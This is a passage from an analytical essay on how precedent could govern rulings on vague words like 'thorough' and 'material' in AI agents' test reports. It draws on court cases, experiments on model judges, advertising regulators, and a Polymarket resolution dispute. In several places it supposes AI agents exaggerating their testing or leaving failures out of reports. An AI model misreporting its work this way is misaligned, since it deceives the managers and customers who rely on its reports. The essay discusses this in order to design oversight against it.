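Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation" and gives an example from Britain's House of Lords. A doctrine called common employment stopped workers from suing their employer when a fellow worker injured them. The judges avoided the doctrine by reading the old cases as covering only workers engaged in the same activity. This move relies on a fact in the earlier case that the first court didn't mention in its reason, whereas ordinary distinguishing relies on a new fact in the later case.

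If later courts may freely narrow a precedent's stated reasons, those reasons stop mattering. Mullins proves that the reason model then reduces to a weaker "result model", in which a precedent binds only when the new facts are at least as strong for the side that won. The double-charge ruling would then bind only when a failure affects payments, recurs, and has no excuse that was absent the first time. Mullins would treat restrictive reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which needs a different justification from distinguishing. A company could apply this by letting any panel distinguish a ruling but only a larger panel narrow it.

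### Holmes at the railway crossing

The US Supreme Court once tried to settle what "reasonable care" requires at a railway crossing. Nathan Goodman was driving a truck over a crossing in daylight when a train traveling at 60 miles an hour or more killed him. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, and according to his widow, a building beside the track hid the line until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. A jury found for her, but the Court overturned the verdict. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near "must stop and get out of his vehicle".

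Juries normally decide what reasonable care requires. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927), a court should decide instead when a clear standard of conduct resolves the question. Justice Holmes's opinion turned an open standard into something close to a rule, which lower courts could apply without asking what a careful driver would have done.

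Courts applied the rule from *Goodman* to John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois. He stopped, looked and listened before a crossing with several tracks, but a row of boxcars blocked his view. He heard no bell or whistle, drove on, and was hit by a passenger train. The trial judge ruled against him without letting the jury decide, and the appeals court agreed because of *Goodman*, which had made the result predictable.

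In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained that drivers rarely get out to look for trains, and that doing so is often useless and sometimes dangerous. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so it can appear while the driver is walking back to his seat. Pokora also had nowhere safe to leave the truck. The Court held that a jury should decide whether he had been careful.

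Cardozo kept the result in *Goodman* but not the duty to get out. He said Goodman had a clear space of 18 feet in which the train was plainly visible, and lost because he failed to look. Holmes's remark about getting out was therefore unnecessary. In the reason model, this looks like restrictive reinterpretation, because the Court replaced Holmes's broad reason with a narrower one based on the facts. Drivers got a fairer test but could be less sure how a court would apply it.

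Cardozo also warned judges to be especially careful about setting standards when there is "no background of experience" from which they have emerged. The first rulings on reports by AI agents lack that background. Engineers have argued for decades about which bugs should delay a release, but they have had little time to develop customs about what an agent may call "thorough".

Schauer argues that rules and standards tend to converge in use, as people add exceptions to rigid rules and develop tests for open standards. The railway cases moved toward a rule and then back toward a standard within seven years. If Schauer is right, a company's first choice between a threshold for "material" and an open standard may matter less than how quickly it can revise either one.

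Kaplow treats precedent as a way of turning a standard into a rule. A court that makes law this way has to work out only the situations that arise, whereas someone who writes a rule in advance also has to consider some that never do. Suppose each panel ruling costs $1,500 and there are forty recurring questions. Settling them costs the company $60,000, compared with the $200,000 it might have spent on definitions beforehand, though the saving lasts only if the rulings are good enough to keep.

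### Past decisions compared with written guidelines

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions help people and models judge new cases better than written guidelines do. One task was to decide whether to remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as members of one of two groups would. Members of both groups had often seen toxic posts, but only those in one group had been personally targeted by them.

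For each new item, software retrieved the 15 past items with the most similar text. A person or model marked which of them were good precedents, and the new item got the most common decision among those. In a tie, it got the same decision as the closest precedent. In the comparison condition, participants read the community's rules or the rating guidelines and made their own decision. Ninety-five people took part, and the model was a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

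The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose when precedents replaced guidelines.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, not personally targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters, personally targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| "Am I the Asshole" community | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains were statistically significant for both people and the model in the first four groups, but for neither in the fifth, where users ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents had less to clarify in this community because its moderators are tolerant.

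These large gains come from small samples. Human participants judged the comments in batches of ten, and the result for people in the coronavirus community comes from a single batch. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old, and a current model might follow written guidelines better.

The participants who marked precedents also gave their own final decision, which could differ from the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions, made after reading relevant cases, were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In the fifth group, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. On the whole, though, the experiment supports making precedents binding rather than only showing them as examples.

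The number of retrieved cases also affected accuracy. With only one or three, accuracy was unpredictable. In some groups it stopped improving at three or five cases, while in the games community it was still rising at ten. A panel's first few rulings on "thoroughly" may therefore do little to help decide the next dispute, especially if they concern very different test runs.

The experiment measured accuracy against the group's own judgments, using the moderators' decisions for the Reddit comments and the group's average rating for the posts. The results are therefore good evidence that precedents make a group's decisions more predictable, but they cannot show that the decisions were right. If moderators had removed every comment that criticized them, a method that did the same would have scored highly.

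### Changing only the recorded outcome

More recently, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how a precedent's facts and its recorded decision each affect a model's decision. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, they gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, each with its facts and a recorded decision, "approve" or "deny". They changed the recorded decisions while keeping the facts the same, and separately changed the facts.

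Most of the work used paraphrases of nine real policies, including refund rules for the game store Steam and Apple's warranty. One of the researchers wrote 310 requests that looked like close calls. The main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided each one four times without precedents, and the researchers kept the 65 that it sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each request then got six near-copies with a few details changed, three that should be approved under the policy and three that should be denied.

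In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game that had lost its advertised cooperative mode after an update. He had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when three similar cases were recorded as denials, and in all six when the same cases were recorded as approvals.

The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates across all 65 requests. Without precedents, it approved 55.1 percent of the time.

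| Recorded decision on the past cases | Facts of the past cases support approval | Facts of the past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average, and by 33 points in GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of policies, which the researchers wrote for fictional organizations, the increase was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Reasoning before answering reduced DeepSeek's increase on the fictional policies from 55 to 38 points.

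The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When those cases had no recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that a request looks weaker beside stronger ones. For example, a customer who played for three hours stands out next to three who each played for under two.

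The stronger cases may have corrected the model's judgment by showing that a request lacked something the policy required. If so, they should have reduced approval mainly on requests that the policy didn't support. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. Approvable past cases reduced the model's approval by about 25 points on requests that these people would approve and by about 23 points on those they would deny.

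The two effects partly cancel when every past case has the right label. DeepSeek approved 44.1 percent of requests after three correct approvals and 28.7 percent after three correct denials, a gap of only about 15 points. Even after three correct approvals, it approved less often than it did with no precedents. A company that adds accurate past decisions to a model judge's instructions could therefore make the judge stricter without meaning to.

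Following a recorded decision on a close call can be reasonable, because the policy leaves the answer open and the purpose of precedent is to treat similar customers alike. Precedents mattered far more in the study by Yao and colleagues than in the experiments by Katz and Zamir. Yao and colleagues recorded only facts and outcomes in their past cases, whereas in Horty's model the stated reason determines what a precedent settles. The study therefore tested something closer to the result model, and a model judge might respond differently if each ruling included its reasons.

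### What happens after a wrong first ruling

Suppose the first panel gets the refund dispute wrong and records the four failures as immaterial because the currency is little used. Under the reason model, that decision ranks the currency's rarity above the effect on payments, so later panels have to excuse similar failures unless they can find a difference between the cases. The experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that a model judge would often do the same even if no legal theory required it, because the recorded outcome influences its decision.

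The damage would be greatest in disputes that closely resemble the first. Changing the recorded decisions in past cases moved DeepSeek's approvals by 43 points when those cases were near-copies of the request being judged, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different customer's request under the same policy. A wrong ruling on refunds might therefore strongly affect the next refund dispute but have little effect on a dispute about slow payments. However, the judge's decision on the next refund dispute also goes into the records, where it can influence a third. Yao and colleagues did not feed decisions back in this way, so their results don't show how far such an error would spread.

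Under Chen and Zhang's voting method, an error could become entrenched. If a library holds only one relevant ruling and it is wrong, the error wins the vote one to nothing. Once a second case follows that ruling, the error wins two to nothing. Later judges can avoid following the error only by refusing to select the old cases as precedents.

The company can reduce this risk by having several panels decide the first disputes without seeing each other's rulings. If each ruling has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of nine rulings on near-identical disputes will be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the panels' mistakes are independent, so it would not apply to nine copies of the same model.

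Another precaution is to recheck old rulings before using them. Yao and colleagues had a second model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, and replaced the recorded decision with the new one. Rechecking reduced their planned measure of how far wrong labels shifted decisions by an estimated 31 to 50 percent, short of their 70 percent target. It did better by another measure. When they reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions, choosing the cases most likely to be retrieved, the errors shifted new decisions by 40 points without rechecking and by 5 to 10 points with it. But the second model also made errors, and rechecking would be less useful for a disputed word like "material", where there may be no more reason to trust the second model than the first panel.

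Courts can remove a bad precedent altogether. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two ways a ruling loses its binding force. A court with the necessary power can overrule it, or the judges who made it may turn out to have ignored an earlier ruling that bound them. The second doctrine could preserve an error, because if a later panel overlooked the mistaken ruling on refunds and decided a similar case correctly, the correct decision would lose its force.

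Busy panels will sometimes contradict each other, but Horty's basic model assumes that they don't. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a version in which a new decision may rest on conflicting precedents but must not add a new conflict. Suppose a hurried panel excused a double charge that had happened only once, on the grounds that it was rare, and the panel in the appendix case, unaware of this, decided the other way. The four refund failures would still count as material, because they recur and the hurried panel's case did not. A rare double charge that happened once could go either way, because the two precedents support opposite answers. When both answers are permitted, Canavotto suggests preferring the decision that fewer precedents contradict, provided that at least as many support it.

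A panel's mistake is harder to discover when it wrongly rules that a failure is immaterial. Agents will leave the failure out of future reports, so the manager who approves the release won't know that there is anything to dispute, and the company may not correct the ruling until customers complain. The Supreme Court reconsidered its mistake in *Goodman* because a train hit somebody who then sued. If a panel wrongly rules that a failure is material, agents will mention it in future reports, and readers will lose a few seconds. A company should therefore review its "not material" rulings more often than the others.

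Chen and Zhang found that in most groups precedents helped only when they were binding, which is evidence against treating early rulings as suggestions. A better compromise would be to make rulings binding on the judges who handle routine reports, while a senior panel regularly re-decides a sample of old disputes without seeing the original outcomes. The panel could overrule the old rulings where its answers differ.

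### An experiment on predictability and correctness

Neither experiment shows whether precedent would make rulings on "material" both more predictable and more accurate. Chen and Zhang measured agreement with a group's own decisions, and Yao and colleagues chose requests on which the main model was undecided. To separate accuracy from predictability, researchers need a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on past rulings.

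The test from *TSC* is what a reasonable reader would consider important, which suggests a way to establish correct answers. Researchers could write 120 reports that all end with "no material problems" and attach a complete test log to each. Thirty release managers who don't know about any rulings would read the logs and say whether they would have wanted to hear about the failures before deciding on the release. If at least 24 of the 30 agree on a report, their answer counts as correct.

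The researchers would then set up 24 libraries of precedents, each starting with the same report, one on which the managers clearly agreed. The first ruling would match the managers' answer in twelve libraries and be deliberately wrong in the other twelve. Half of the libraries in each group would record the reasons for each ruling and half only the outcome, to test whether recording reasons limits the spread of an error. Model judges would decide the remaining 119 reports in random order, adding each ruling to their own library. Other judges would decide the same reports with only the *TSC* test, or with written guidelines.

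Before each ruling, someone who has read that library states how likely the judge is to call the failure material. The accuracy of these forecasts measures predictability, and the rulings' agreement with the managers measures correctness. If forecasts are 85 percent accurate in both groups of libraries, but rulings match the managers 80 percent of the time in libraries that started with a correct ruling and 60 percent in those that started with a wrong one, precedent has made the rulings predictable without making them correct. If the two groups reach the same level of correctness after about thirty rulings, the effect of early errors fades, and a wrong first ruling is less of a risk for the company.

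The managers will split almost evenly on some reports, as sensible engineers do on the four refund failures. The experiment can't score rulings on these reports as right or wrong, but it can show whether libraries with different first rulings lead to different verdicts. If they do, the verdict depends partly on which dispute happened to come first. A company might accept that for a true borderline case, since agents could at least learn the answer before writing their next report.

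## Whether an adjudicating body could handle the volume and who would accept its rulings

An agent that makes 3,000 claims a day makes about 1.1 million a year. A panel that spends an hour on each dispute could hear roughly 2,000 a year, or one claim in 550. Precedent helps only if those few rulings settle disputes the panel never hears, and if the people who lose accept the result. Several bodies outside the courts already face similar problems when they judge vague statements or apply vague policies.

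### Advertisers, platforms and politicians

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges claims similar to the agent's. Its code forbids ads that materially mislead, allows obvious exaggeration, and requires advertisers to hold evidence for any claim that consumers would take as objective. Anyone can complain for free. Staff close most complaints themselves, either because the ad breaks no rule or because the advertiser agrees to change it. For the rest, they ask the advertiser for its evidence and draft a recommendation. A council made up mostly of people from outside advertising then decides based on the ad's overall impression.

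The ASA publishes its rulings with reasons. Earlier rulings guide the council but don't strictly bind it, and a sister committee turns them into free advice that advertisers can search by topic, such as "natural" or "free". Tens of thousands of complaints a year lead to only a few hundred formal rulings. But in 2024 advertisers changed or withdrew about 34,000 ads. In more than nine in ten of those cases, the ASA's monitoring software, which scanned some 28 million ads that year, had helped staff find the problem.

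In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of a nonprofit, mostly hears challenges that companies bring against their competitors' ads. The challenger pays a fee, and the advertiser has to show a reasonable basis for its claim. The NAD's lawyers cite their earlier decisions on similar claims, and a losing advertiser can appeal to a separate review board. The NAD handles roughly one or two hundred cases a year and issues a reasoned decision in most of them.

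Meta's Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, under policies that use vague words such as "glorify". Users can appeal to it after exhausting Meta's own process. The board picks a few cases, a panel drafts each full decision, and the full board approves it. Under the board's charter, earlier decisions have "precedential value" when the facts and policies are similar. In 2023 users sent it about 400,000 appeals and it issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals.

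PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rates politicians' statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A reporter researches the statement and proposes a rating, and three editors vote on it. They discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether someone could read it another way, what evidence the speaker offered, and how PolitiFact has ruled on similar statements. The editors have to consider old ratings but may depart from them, which is a modest form of precedent. Nobody can calculate what share of disputes PolitiFact decides, because its journalists choose statements from everything politicians say.

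The NAD can decide most of its cases because its fee keeps out anyone without a serious stake in the outcome. The Oversight Board charges nothing, so it has to turn nearly everyone away. A company that let its customers dispute agents' reports for free would probably have to turn most of them away too.

### Choosing which disputes to hear

Suppose people dispute 1,000 of the agents' claims in a month. The company sorts the disputes by the question they raise and finds that ten questions account for 700 of them. One is whether an agent that skipped tests of card payments can call its testing "thorough". The panel hears one dispute on each of the ten questions and publishes its reasons, and software applies the rulings to the other 690. If the software matches disputes to rulings correctly 95 percent of the time, ten hearings settle 700 disputes, about 35 of them wrongly, and leave 300 unresolved.

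Kaplow's cost comparison favors starting with the questions that recur most, but the panel should also consider how much the model judges disagree. If they always agree on a question that comes up 200 times, and spot checks show that engineers agree with them, a ruling would add little. A question that comes up 80 times and splits the judges evenly is a better use of the panel's time. Among the disputes that raise the same question, the panel should pick one with few unusual features, because a later panel could cite any of those features as a reason not to follow the ruling.

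Applying a ruling automatically to later cases is harder for claims by AI systems than for social media posts. When the Oversight Board rules on a photograph, Meta can search for identical copies in a similar context and treat them the same way. But the sentence "I tested the service thoroughly" can be true of one test log and false of another, so the software has to compare the logs. Published reasons make this possible by identifying which features of the log mattered. If the panel wrote only "not thorough", it would be unclear whether the ruling depended on the number of missing tests or on what they covered.

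Complaints also miss some test cases, because readers can't object when a report omits a failure they don't know about. The ASA uses software to look for problem ads that nobody has complained about, and the company could likewise search its logs for failures that the reports omitted.

### Unanimous models decide, split ones go to people

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a working version of escalation for a different purpose, which was to rank language models on mathematics too hard for people to grade in full. A person may not be able to check a 50-page proof, but can often check whether one alleged error is real. They therefore accept an answer if no rival model can produce a "witness" against it, meaning specific evidence, such as a counterexample, that someone can check from a short excerpt.

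Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. The model that wrote the question could then accept an answer or challenge it on the grounds that it contained an error or left out too much to be checked in reasonable time. The answering model could also challenge the question as ambiguous or contradictory, and if it succeeded, neither side won.

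The two models debated each challenge for up to five turns apiece. The six uninvolved models then voted, and their verdict stood if it was unanimous. Models that rejected a challenge for different reasons counted as split. If the vote split, the challenge went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, who saw the claim, the evidence and the debate. A second person reviewed any verdict that the first was unsure of, and a third broke ties.

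Models challenged 618 answers. The panels upheld 566 challenges, rejected 10 and sent 44, about 7 percent, to people (the printed counts add up to 620, not 618). Including other kinds of challenge and trial runs, people judged 186 claims, and the work took about 90 hours. If those hours cover all 186 claims, each took an average of about 29 minutes.

At the same rates, the payment company could handle the volume. If people or rival models challenged a quarter of its agents' 3,000 daily claims, there would be 750 disputes a day. The panel would split on seven percent of them, about 53, and people would need some 25 hours a day to review those, or three to four full-time reviewers. But a vague word will probably split the panel more often than a mathematical error does. If the panel split on 40 percent of the disputes, people would have to review 300 a day, which would take 145 hours. If published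 rulings then served as precedent and settled four out of five of the split disputes, 60 a day would remain, which would take 29 hours.

These results are weak evidence of how well the panels would recognize a bad complaint, since they rejected only 10. In mathematics the challengers were nearly always right, whereas an annoyed customer may challenge an accurate report. Marro and colleagues also warn against extending the method to subjects where correctness is contested. A critic can show that the agent skipped twelve tests of card payments, and anyone can check this in the log, but people still have to decide whether testing without them was "thorough".

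Unanimity is also weaker evidence when the words are vague, as the Thai bar examination study showed, so people would have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts too. Checking two percent of 450 unanimous verdicts a day would mean reviewing nine cases, which would take a little over four hours.

### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

An adjudicating body can decide quickly, follow its earlier ruling, and still fail to persuade the losers. Polymarket is an online market where people bet on events by buying shares that pay $1 if the bet is right. In February 2025 a reporter at the White House asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, why he wasn't wearing a suit. He answered that he would wear a "kostyum" once the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* says this Ukrainian word for a suit can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit. In April Polymarket opened a market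 on whether he would wear a suit before June. This was in effect a bet on peace, and "Yes" shares sold for about six cents.

A second market opened on May 22. It would pay "Yes" if Zelenskyy "is photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" by June 30, according to the terms quoted in Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. The decision was to be based on a "consensus of credible reporting". The terms did not define "suit".

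On June 24 Zelenskyy arrived at a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers that appeared to be made of the same cloth, but their cut was less traditional than a Western business suit's. The BBC and the New York Post called the outfit a suit. A Polymarket account run by members of its community also posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night", according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. A menswear expert quoted in CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* would have written "suit" himself but thought most people would not see the outfit as one. This is a very clear example of a borderline case because everyone had the photographs.

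Polymarket leaves disputed results to UMA, a separate cryptocurrency system. Someone proposes a result and puts down a deposit, and others can challenge it. Holders of UMA's tokens then vote, with more weight for those who commit more tokens. Voters on the losing side forfeit a small part of what they committed. This encourages voters to choose the answer they expect others to choose, which may differ from the one they think is correct.

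The suit question went to a vote three times. Until the market's period ended, the alternative to "Yes" was "no suit yet". Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the shares of voting power.

| Date of the dispute | Suit | No suit, or no suit yet |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | 7.26% | 92.74% |
| June 30 | 6.00% | 94.00% |
| July 4 | 5.44% | 94.55% |

On July 8 the market closed as "No". People had traded $242 million on it.

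The result was predictable. Bankless pointed out before the final vote that the earlier market had closed as "No" even though Zelenskyy wore a similar black outfit in May. One participant quoted by DL News argued that "clearly nothing has changed". Traders evidently expected a "No" vote too, because "Yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the last stage.

Many people who had bet on "Yes" were furious. One called the result the "biggest scam in Polymarket history" and accused "whales", or large token holders, of manipulating the vote, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Others complained that UMA had run a public poll on the question while the dispute was open. These accusations don't prove manipulation, and Bankless noted that either result would have angered one side. But 93 percent of the voting power may belong to very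 few people, and token holders can bet on the markets they vote on.

The "Yes" side also had a more specific grievance. The terms referred to what credible reporters wrote, and several major outlets had written "suit". But the voters, who controlled the money, followed their own earlier answer instead.

Similar disputes continued in June 2026, when a market with $345 million at stake depended on whether an interim deal between the US and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half the voting power, according to Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026). The next month two investors sued Polymarket over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin. The market had closed as "No" although Strategy had disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing, according to Haberler's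 *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026). Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on a lawsuit that week alleging that Polymarket's way of settling the truth is open to manipulation.

### Why a community needs one recognized answer

*What Is Law?* (2012), by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, long predates this dispute but offers a theory of what went wrong. They ask how a community can enforce rules when ordinary people, rather than a government, punish violations. In their model, two buyers deal with one seller and can punish bad conduct only by refusing to buy. A buyer who boycotts gives something up, and the boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join.

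Suppose a supplier saves $80,000 by letting its agents exaggerate their testing, but loses $50,000 in profit for each customer who leaves. It still comes out $30,000 ahead if one of its two customers leaves, but loses $20,000 if both do. Each customer will therefore leave only if she expects the other to leave too. But one thinks "thorough" testing requires running every test of card payments, while the other thinks running 90 percent of the suite is enough. Neither can predict what the other will treat as a violation, so neither leaves and the supplier keeps exaggerating.

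Hadfield and Weingast argue that the two buyers need a shared way to classify conduct as wrongful or not, and that each must know it and know that the other does too. New cases will always expose gaps in this classification, so the buyers also need a single recognized source to fill them. Two rival sources would recreate the original problem whenever they disagreed. A buyer who disagrees with some rulings will still take part as long as the classifications are close enough to her own views that coordinated punishment is worth more to her than acting alone.

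The suit market lacked a single recognized source because its terms referred to the press and its procedure referred to the token holders. A company could make the same mistake by promising that "thorough" has its ordinary meaning and then letting a panel develop a technical one. It should state in its contracts that the panel's published rulings determine what the word means, and print the relevant ruling next to each report for readers who have never seen the contract.

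### The missing political community

Agreement on a single source doesn't show that the source has any right to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to power, that someone exercises it rightfully. By this definition, a body can be accurate and still lack legitimacy. Meta's Oversight Board, the main example, gives reasons, hears appeals and aspires to precedent. Such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but they justify only how Meta moderates speech, not why it should hold so much power over speech.

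In the article that proposed an AI Court, Abiri made the same objection to AI companies that write their own constitutions. These companies ask the public to trust them with political choices it never delegated to them. Laws have authority partly because people can regard them as the work of their own community. A company that sells the same model in a hundred countries has no such community behind it, and a more careful procedure would not create one.

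The strength of this objection depends on whose acceptance the body needs. The payment company's release manager accepts the panel because he works there, and the agent's supplier accepts it by signing a contract, so neither case requires a public vote. Even Abiri would reserve public rulemaking for systems that significantly affect speech, access to opportunities, or legal and administrative outcomes, and thinks publication and registration may be enough for other systems. The objection becomes serious if one company's panel starts to decide what "safe" means for hospitals, schools and everyone else who uses the company's models.

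### Models that settle a word without anyone noticing

A company could avoid the question of adjudication by leaving vague words to a model and never announcing that anyone had decided what they mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes the harm this would do. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a model is given a term with several legitimate readings and produces only one, bypassing the ways people usually argue about meaning. Its definition of "ambiguity" includes vagueness.

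In one example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case because it contains passages that allude to such acts. A "yes" or "no" answer leaves this out, though a librarian might need to know why the case is hard.

People often settle what ambiguous words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ because one model answers a huge number of questions, users tend to treat a confident answer as final, and nobody can appeal to a recognizable author or procedure. The power to decide what a word means moves from judges, juries or the people affected to whoever designed the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, and they are concerned with the cases in which that choice does harm.

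Gur-Arieh and colleagues also question He and colleagues' approach of rewriting rules to reduce disagreement among model judges. They think the disagreement shows that reasonable people can read the principle in more than one way. Full agreement among models might be worse, because it would make one reading look like the only one. This is a strong objection to letting unanimous panels make the final decision on what counts as "safe". The objection is weaker for a word like "thorough", where the company may only need a convention and most readers would accept any sensible one.

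The objection also conflicts with Hadfield and Weingast's theory, since a single recognized source will crowd out other readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how courts manage this. Some judges decide only the dispute before them and avoid broad theory, and doctrines about timing let courts postpone a question until the wider debate has matured. In its first months, the panel could likewise rule that a particular test run was not thorough because it skipped card payments, without defining thoroughness in general. Its model judges would need a third answer, "unsettled", which sends the case to a person.

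### Earning acceptance by results

Defenders of a voluntary body can reply that the advertising regulators have no democratic mandate either. The ASA can't fine anyone, and no advertiser has to take part in the NAD's process. Yet most advertisers comply with both, and the NAD reports a compliance rate above 90 percent. Businesses presumably accept rulings they dislike because the process is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit and restrains their competitors too. A body that judged agents' reports well for several years might gain similar acceptance from suppliers and their customers.

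The reply is partly right, but both regulators have outside support. The ASA can refer stubborn advertisers to public enforcement agencies, and the NAD can refer them to the Federal Trade Commission. Publishers may also refuse an ad that breaks the ASA's code. Their record shows that a private body can do well with the backing of a public one, but it is weaker evidence about a body without that support. People kept betting hundreds of millions of dollars on Polymarket under UMA's procedure after the suit dispute, so continued use is a poor measure of whether the losers think a ruling was fair.

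Following legal forms may help rulings gain acceptance in the meantime. Abiri cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people regarded online censorship as more legitimate when it followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guarantees of rights. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect than legal form. This also means that a company could gain acceptance for a bad panel by making it look like a court.

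Abiri's own safeguard is contestation, a "credible second look". Someone who objects to a decision needs an easy way to challenge it, a review by people both sides recognize as impartial, and a remedy that corrects the result and, where necessary, the rule. The reviewers must have access to the full record, and the company must not choose which challenges they hear. Deadlines should be short and public, and silence should not count as a refusal. A public register should list the appeals, their outcomes and any rules changed in response.

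For the payment service, the supplier would have perhaps five days to challenge a finding that its agent's report was false. The supplier and the company would jointly choose a reviewer, who would get the complete test log and have ten days to answer, with reasons that refer to the panel's earlier rulings. The register would then provide evidence about the panel. If suppliers brought 200 appeals in a year and won none, they would have good reason to suspect that the review was for show. If they won 120, the company would have to ask why its panel was wrong so often.
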